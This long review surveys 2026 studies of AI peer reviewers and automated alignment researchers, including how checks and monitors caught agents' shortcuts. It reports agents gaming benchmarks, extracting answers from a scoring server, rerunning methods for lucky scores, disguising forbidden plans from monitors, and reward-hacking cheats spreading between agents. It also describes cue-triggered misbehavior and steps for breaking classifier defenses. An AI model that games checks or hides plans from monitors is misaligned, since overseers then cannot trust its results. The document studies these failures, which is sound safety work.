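*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and compared 12 systems, including its own, Skepthical. It also ran the systems on the unaltered papers to count false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested one checker on planted errors, then examined by hand 316 of the possible errors it flagged in published AI papers.

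| Study | Test papers | Errors the best system found (%) | Errors found by at least one system (%) | Wrong flags (% of all flags) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 71 | – | 3 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81 | – | 13 |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71 | 93 | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 in eight fields | 72 | 83 | Not measured |
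| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 in AI | 60 | – | 17 |

The rates of wrong flags are not fully comparable because Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models and software to make most of the decisions about which flags were wrong, while Bianchi and colleagues used researchers. False alarms also matter to users. When Nguyen and colleagues put a reviewer online, users voted down 283 of its comments. An AI judge, whose labels the team spot-checked, classified 109 of these as false alarms.

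Many of the planted errors were changed signs, inconsistent numbers or misquoted sources, which a reader can find by checking the paper against itself or its references. In most false progress, by contrast, the numbers are right and the inference is wrong. Bianchi and colleagues instructed their checker to ignore choices of experimental design. But AI reviewers can find some faulty designs. The best system in the test by Nguyen and colleagues caught 85% of planted errors in experiments and their analysis, such as reversed cause and effect, but only 47% of small changes to formulas.

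Missing information was harder for the systems to detect. All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The dead salmon analysis also went wrong because it omitted a correction for multiple comparisons. A study that lacks a comparison with a random network or a simple baseline has the same kind of fault.

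*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers criticized weak comparison with baselines especially often. Asking for more baselines in general is less useful than naming the one that would change the conclusion, such as counting words.

A written procedure can help a reviewer find omissions by listing each check to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code the same tools with two sets of instructions. With one-sentence instructions, it read the astrophysics papers without running any calculations and found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check the papers and found 61%, but it still never opened the cited papers, although it was able to. Skepthical, which is required to open cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%.

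More detailed instructions did not always help, and some caused more false alarms. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, found 69% of the astrophysics errors with a 471-word version that mainly listed the kinds of error to look for, compared with 61% with the full instructions. But 17% of its flags on unaltered papers were wrong with the 471-word version, compared with 3% with the full instructions.

### When several checks miss the same errors

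Running several checks on every result helps only to the extent that the checks miss different errors. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems produce 800 false results and each of three checks misses 20% of them. A false result survives if all three checks miss it.

| Assumption about the misses | False results that survive |
| --- | --- |
| Independent of one another | 800 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 6 |
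| All three checks miss the same 80 results, and their other misses are independent | about 81 |
| All three checks miss exactly the same results | 800 × 0.2 = 160 |

In the middle row, each check also misses 80 of the remaining 720 results, or one in nine. All three checks miss only about one of those 720, so almost all the results that pass all three are the other 80, which no check covers and which more checks of the same kinds would not catch.

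AI reviewers partly miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same reviewing system, and each model missed between 28% and 67% of the planted errors. Because some errors were hard for every model, 16.7% got past all six, compared with the 0.7% expected if their misses had been independent. Using all six models was still useful, since it left about two fifths fewer misses than using the best one alone.

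Checks that work in different ways may find fewer of the same errors. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the correlation between the errors that different systems detected in astrophysics papers, where 0 means no more overlap than chance. The correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54 across pairs of systems. For Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, it was 0.27 overall but about 0.04 each for citation errors and numerical errors. Skepthical was the best system on citations, where it had to read the sources, and Claude Code was the best on numerical errors, where it wrote its own calculations.

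If two checks each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8, where r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.04, 37 of the 800 false results would pass both checks, close to the 32 expected if the misses were independent, and with r = 0.54, 101 would pass.

Extra checks also reject more true results. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 5% of true results, and these mistakes are independent, about 14% of true results will fail at least one.

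A laboratory can't count its surviving errors directly because it doesn't know which results are false. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that experts examine a random sample of the claims that AI agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. Suppose the 800 false results came with 9,200 true ones, all of which passed. A sample of 200 accepted results would contain about three false ones if 160 had survived, and probably none if only six had. The audit could therefore distinguish the two cases, provided the experts can recognize errors that the checks missed.

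## What checks caught in the work of AI researchers

In 2026, three teams published detailed records of what went wrong when AI agents did alignment or interpretability research. These agents, called automated researchers, propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human direction.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak language model labels the training data for a stronger one. The strong model might only copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might outperform it.

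In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy with the method − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels and 75% with the method, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

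The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they had used the test questions to choose their methods. The team therefore tried two of the best methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 at judging math answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

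They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but its PGR in the technical report is 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have performed. The team suspects that its own simple way of getting predictions from the base model caused the weak result.

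### Shortcuts to a high score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On the math task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. One agent ignored the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer.
- On the code task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of these groups were usually right.
- Agents wrote tests for the code and ran them, which showed whether it worked without using either model's judgment.
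- Agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR rose.

Extracting answers works because each question has only two possible answers, so changing a prediction either corrects it or makes it wrong. With the accuracies in the example above and 1,000 test questions, correcting one prediction raises the PGR by 0.005, and making one wrong lowers it by the same amount. The agents extracted the answers to the five questions they were least sure about.

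None of the researchers had predicted any of these shortcuts. They disqualified the entries that used them and patched the environment, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

The methods that used shortcuts based on patterns in the math and code data also did well on the team's test questions that differed from the training questions, so that check did not expose them. Reading the methods reveals more, because picking the most common answer requires neither the teacher nor the strong model. A baseline that only counted answers would have shown how high a method could score that way. Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

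### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment with more protection against shortcuts. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small language models to avoid ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks without such measures, errors by automated researchers are likely to be harder to identify than human errors.

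For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, much like the PGR. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

The team stored another benchmark under a user account that the agents could not read, so the agents never saw it. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark.

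The team also had some agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, and let them see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). When the team repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, the winning methods hardly changed the average score on benchmarks that the agents had not optimized for.

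A model can also look safer because it has become less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval for general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's. With the number of questions they used, this rule misses any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported models passed, although instruction-following got worse in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance, so the methods probably reduced capability somewhat.

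In experiments with larger models, the team limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests. The top submission for GLM-4-32B scored 48.0 but refused too often. The best submission that stayed within the limit scored 21.6. Without the limit, the team would have reported more than twice as much progress, and the model would have been less willing to help.

### The best of 150 scores

The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trying so many methods biases the best score upward, as happens when a researcher reports the best of ten versions of a method.

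*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected exaggeration when the test data are fresh:

exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the methods. The last factor, κ, is how many standard deviations the best of a given number of random draws lies above the average. For 150 draws from a normal distribution, κ is about 2.65.

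Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points. Then h² is 0, and the best score will be about 8 points too high. Now suppose the methods' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and h² is 16/25, or 0.64. The best method will seem about 13 points better than average, but nearly 5 of those will be luck. These figures are only a rough guide to a real search, in which later methods build on earlier ones.

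*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that when researchers tuned a system and reported the winning version's score, that score was consistently biased upward. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a different test for the one they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents situations that might bring out the failure and another judges the responses.

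For two of the failures, they also audited methods from different points in the ranking. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The deception method ranked near the bottom improved the model's score on every benchmark but made it do worse in the audit. The top-ranked method did no better than the one near the middle. Selection bias could contribute, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that the benchmarks or the small models had reached their limits. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanations are right.

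In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, so Petri was no longer an independent test and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

Automated researchers can introduce selection bias into their reports without anyone noticing. Luo and colleagues gave two earlier systems five experiments to choose from, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems favored experiments with high test scores, even when their training and validation results were weak.

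### The comparison with human researchers

Chen's team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers had worked on. However, the agents revised their ideas many times after seeing results. The researchers could not do this, because they submitted written proposals that the team then implemented and tested.

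The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human score is used. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, with six human proposals that averaged 20%. This compares the best of many attempts with an average. Anthropic puts the lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. Neither Anthropic nor Chen's team treats the comparison as direct, and both see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

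### Cheating that the monitors found

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system froze the paper before any results existed, so the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit them. One AI monitor checked the code for benchmark data and for help from stronger models, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

After the runs, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. The team confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the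 top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% is a minimum, since it includes only cheating that the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not. The agents and the code monitors ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots. Planting known examples of cheating in the records would show how many the monitors miss.

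### An agent that seemed to match the experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. The agent received a list of each circuit's parts, most of them attention heads. It ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per part, described what the part did, and grouped parts that did the same job. GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to the ones human experts had published. The agent's results seemed competitive with the experts'.

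The team also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one step. This simple baseline did about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments, so the scores provide no evidence that designing them helped. The scores don't show that the experiments were useless either, because the comparison didn't cover how the agent reached its answer.

The published answers were not always reliable. In one circuit, the experts had described a head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost points for disagreeing with the published answer.

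Claude had also memorized some of the answers. When the team asked about the circuit for the names task without providing any experimental results, Claude listed the circuit's heads and their published roles. This memorization was easy to miss, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, usually avoided the original terms and still made mistakes. On other tasks, Claude could guess plausible roles. Memorization could also have helped with the ten replications of published findings that MechEvalAgent examined.

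To see whether the agent relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results for the names task with randomly shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude had relied only on memory, its score would have stayed the same even at α = 1, where no real evidence is left. The score fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the evidence mattered. It hardly fell at lower values, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it could still make out the results through the noise. This check applies the idea behind testing a method on a random network to the evidence that an agent receives.

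### Swapping parts that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Some of a head's weights determine which words it reads from, and others determine what information it passes on. The team exchanged each set separately for every pair of heads and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They defined the distance between two heads as the average of the two changes.

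A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

The team averaged these scores over each circuit for five of the six tasks. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the experts' groupings more closely.

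The test's score depends only on the grouping, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change it. The test might also reject a correct grouping, because two heads in different layers may do the same job but read their information in different forms, and swapping their weights would then disrupt both.

Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which would bring back selection bias. The agent's best run on the circuit for predicting acronyms scored 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16, but its runs averaged −0.02.

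### Cheating that spreads between agents

In both of the studies with Anthropic, the agents could read one another's findings and code. This probably helps them, since the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when Chen's team removed the shared forum in one run on flattery. But it also lets them copy one another's cheats.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

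Rejecting nearly every cheat did not fully stop cheating from spreading to later work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat then cheated themselves.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

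The results may not apply to every model or kind of research. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test.

In these experiments, the agents doing the work saw cheats that had been accepted. The experiments did not test whether an AI reviewer would become more lenient after seeing the same record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When cheats cluster like this, an audit of accepted results should sample from many teams, because a sample from only a few could easily miss the teams where most of the cheating happened.

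## Whether AI can devise a new test

People designed the checks that caught the automated researchers' shortcuts, even where AI monitors ran the checks. Whether an AI system could design such checks depends partly on how the success of a test is determined. Sometimes a program can detect a refutation, but in other cases someone has to judge whether an experiment's result counts against the claim.

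*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that meets a claim's conditions but makes its proposition false. This definition fits the cases a program can settle, such as attacks on image classifiers, where the program can check both the size of the change to the image and the resulting label. An agent can therefore try thousands of bad ideas without taking up anyone's time.

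A proof-checking program can verify few claims about what happens inside a network. It could have confirmed Farquhar and colleagues' proof that the CCS loss fits any yes-or-no property. But Hase and colleagues' test assumed that edits should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds a fact, and a critic could dispute that assumption.

### Breaking published defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defenses for image classifiers. It included 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 textbook versions that Google had rewritten for a self-study course. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a set limit. The defense counted as broken if the alterations cut its accuracy by more than half.

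Carlini and colleagues had the agent follow the steps a human expert would take:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image.
2. Rewrite the code so that it yields a gradient.
3. Take one step along the gradient to see whether it leads toward a wrong answer.
4. Repeat in many small steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 published defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Many of its failures were therefore ordinary programming problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures had more to do with research skill. When a defense masked its gradient, the model never found the right way around it, something Athalye and colleagues had done by hand in 2018.

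| Agent | Published defenses broken (%) | Textbook versions broken (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 existing attack algorithms, mostly by recombining known parts, and the paper argues that any defense should at least face this kind of automated testing. Recombination can be enough to refute a claim, since Tramèr and colleagues also broke thirteen defenses without new techniques. But an agent's failure to break a defense is as hard to interpret as a person's.

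### Refuting mathematical conjectures

AI systems have refuted several well-known mathematical conjectures in 2026. In May, OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. In July, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions have polynomial inverses.

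The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis stated that no algorithm could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, which Claude discovered, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. This saves only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, but any reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the hypothesis.

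The algorithm computes selected entries of a large matrix product. It starts from a 1982 method for computing the whole product and leaves out operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this approach with other algebraic identities, without success, before an AI system found a version that worked. The two experts then simplified and extended the result, and Claude verified the main theorems in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

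Researchers had stated the 3SUM hypothesis precisely long before Claude refuted it. A claim in ordinary language must first be translated into a formal statement, and the translation can be wrong. *Learning to Disprove* (2026), which trains models to produce counterexamples that a proof checker can verify, used software to translate problems from four textbooks into 1,058 formal problems. Some translations were inaccurate, so the paper reports how many problems each model solved rather than success rates. A proof checker can't detect these errors because it checks a proof only against the formal statement. In interpretability, turning a vague claim into one that could fail often takes most of the effort, as Leavitt and Morcos showed when they rewrote a single hypothesis several times.

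### Proposing a paper's missing experiments

When no program can measure whether a test is good, researchers can compare an AI system's proposals with the experiments that people chose to run. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, an online post from July 2026, made this comparison for four recent AI safety papers. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into findings and hid all but the main one. Seven models then proposed up to 64 experiments that a complete version of the paper would include, such as controls, tests on other models, and ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters.

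Each proposal had to specify what to change, what to measure and what the result would show. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a hidden experiment as recovered only if a proposal changed the same thing in the same way. The predicted outcome did not have to match.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Recovered by the best model (average of four runs) | Recovered by any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
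| Teaching a model values through documents | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their answers | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment during early training | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Misbehavior that appears only after certain cues | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last paper's main finding was that models trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to fish or the sea. The two recovered experiments, varying the mixture and trying to remove the problem with further safety training, were natural next steps.

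The other five were about inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. No model proposed testing this technique. Even after the team revealed one of these findings, none of the three models it retested proposed the two hardest remaining experiments.

The models' misses don't necessarily reflect poor judgment, because inoculation prompting took the paper in a new direction and wasn't a control its main finding required. GPT-5.5 proposed making the other recipes poisonous and the fish recipes harmless, which would show whether the effect depended on fish. This is a good test of the claim, but the scoring credited only experiments in the original paper. It also didn't penalize poor proposals, so a model could recover six experiments and make 58 useless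 suggestions without lowering its score.

The post covers only four papers, and the differences between models are mostly within the noise. The post originally excluded two models' results on the third paper because those models reported recognizing it. A commenter pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was older than the paper, and the post's author agreed that the test for memorization had been poor. Including the two models could only have raised that paper's total of 7.

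### Noticing that a good fit is wrong

Before anyone can devise a new test, they have to suspect that a good-looking result is wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) measured whether agents do this in a standard laboratory problem. The agent heats a simulated plate of unknown material and fits a heat-flow model to the temperature readings. It reports three properties of the material, such as how well it conducts heat, and gives each a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability.

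In some tasks, the plate has a feature that the heat-flow model lacks, such as a glued joint. In one example, the best fit looked nearly perfect but underestimated the conductivity by 12%. The agent could design up to four more experiments, and its instructions did not list possible faults.

The score for each range is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale. Lower is better, so an agent does best by reporting its real uncertainty. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, while a narrow range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

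When the heat-flow model lacked relevant physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94% of the time. The other seven AI models' ranges did so between 20% and 62% of the time. The two successful AI models chose experiments in which the faulty heat-flow model was still accurate, such as heating the plate gently, rather than simply giving wide ranges. This helped even when the agent didn't know what was wrong. In runs where Astra never named the missing physics, its ranges still contained the true value 82% of the time.

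Most AI models could choose the right heat-flow model from a list, but they usually failed to recognize when every model on the list was wrong. Only three tasks tested the latter. At its highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as Astra but used many times more reasoning. Asking for wider ranges did not help.

Weston and colleagues chose faults that experts in heat measurement already know. Their results show that the best current models can often deal with a fault that nobody has pointed out, at least when it is familiar. Faults such as dormant pathways and masked gradients were less familiar when researchers first tested for them.

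### Acting on a known flaw

An agent may also learn of a flaw and fail to act on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The graders gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

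The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside a network, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, both an AI reviewer and the human grader said that one agent had "hand-picked" the traits it studied. The AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. However, one agent did compare its method with a rival method that had the same training budget. The result refuted the agent's headline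 claim, and the agent did not find a better claim afterward.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would have recognized a good paper.

### The case for volume

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much "research taste", a good sense of which ideas will work, if they can try enough ideas. Its weak-to-strong study cost $22 per agent-hour, cheap enough that agents could pursue directions an experienced researcher would have abandoned. The main bottleneck in alignment research would then be evaluation, or making sure the experiments can be trusted.

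The attempts have to differ from one another for this to work. When Anthropic did not give the agents different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each agent even a vague suggestion prevented this, but prescribing a workflow made the results worse.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from another part of the study by Chen and colleagues. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. All the agents had read the same survey of published methods, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair trial. The result therefore shows that these agents didn't need a person to choose the direction, not that human ideas are useless. The agents also had benchmarks they could use to check which ideas worked.

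*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers now have less excuse for not seriously trying to refute a claim, because agents have made such attempts much faster. It proposes judging claims produced with agents' help first by whether they have survived these attempts.

However, a true claim will fail some tests by chance if an agent runs enough of them, just as some voxels in the dead salmon's fMRI scan seemed active. A stricter threshold can filter out these chance failures, but someone still has to decide whether a real failure matters to the claim.

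Models have so far been worse than researchers at a related task, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

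The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs before giving their final scores, but the models could not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter doubted that either group had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement between people, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed.

### The case that errors will escape review

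In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Alignment research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

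Training an agent on human approval could raise the share of its errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers would notice half of them. If training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 55 remain, and reviewers would notice only 5 of those. The research has improved, but the share of errors that reviewers would miss has risen from 50% to 91%.

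AI agents may also make errors unlike those people make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily change it, but reviewers might never think to check. Later, agents' arguments may rest on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

Different agents may also make the same errors, because they share weights, training data and methods. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it looks. If ten papers call a new model safe and all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, ten more papers that rely on it would not lower that chance.

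In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, the medium they once thought carried light waves. But AI developers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken assessment if it leads them to release a dangerous model.

These arguments don't depend on AI being bad at devising tests, since agents could devise thousands of good ones and still all overlook the same flaw. But the argument about approval is much weaker when a program verifies the refutation, because an agent can't get a false proof past a proof checker. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions, so the case depends on AI errors being harder to detect than human ones. They give reasons to expect this but no direct measurement.

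### Observations that would favor each view

Both views make evaluation the limiting step. They disagree about how far cheap, plentiful experiments can make up for weaknesses in judgment.

If quantity can replace good judgment about which tests to run, agents should find more of the important tests as they make more proposals. The evidence from the four safety papers is mixed. For the paper on teaching values, the models together recovered 6 of 8 hidden experiments with 4 proposals per run and all 8 with 16. For the paper on hidden misbehavior, they recovered 2 of 7 with 4 proposals per run and still only 2 with 64.

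A more direct experiment would give agents studies that contain a real mistake and ask them to find the experiment that exposed it. The studies would have to be unpublished or newer than the models' training data, because current models have probably read about the tests that people devised for BERT, CCS, ROME and DAS. The agents would also have to pick the decisive test from their own proposals. Success at both steps would be strong evidence for the volume view, especially if the claims that survived held up in later work as often as those of human researchers.

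If the opposing view is right, experts who audit accepted work would find more undetected errors in research by AI than in comparable research by people. Different agents would also make the same errors more often than different people do, and reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors the longer agents were trained on their approval. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest using tasks that only experts can judge and checking nonexperts' approvals against the experts' answers.

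Some of these results could occur together. Agents might find most of the tests that people would have thought of and make fewer errors overall, while a larger share of the remaining errors escapes review.
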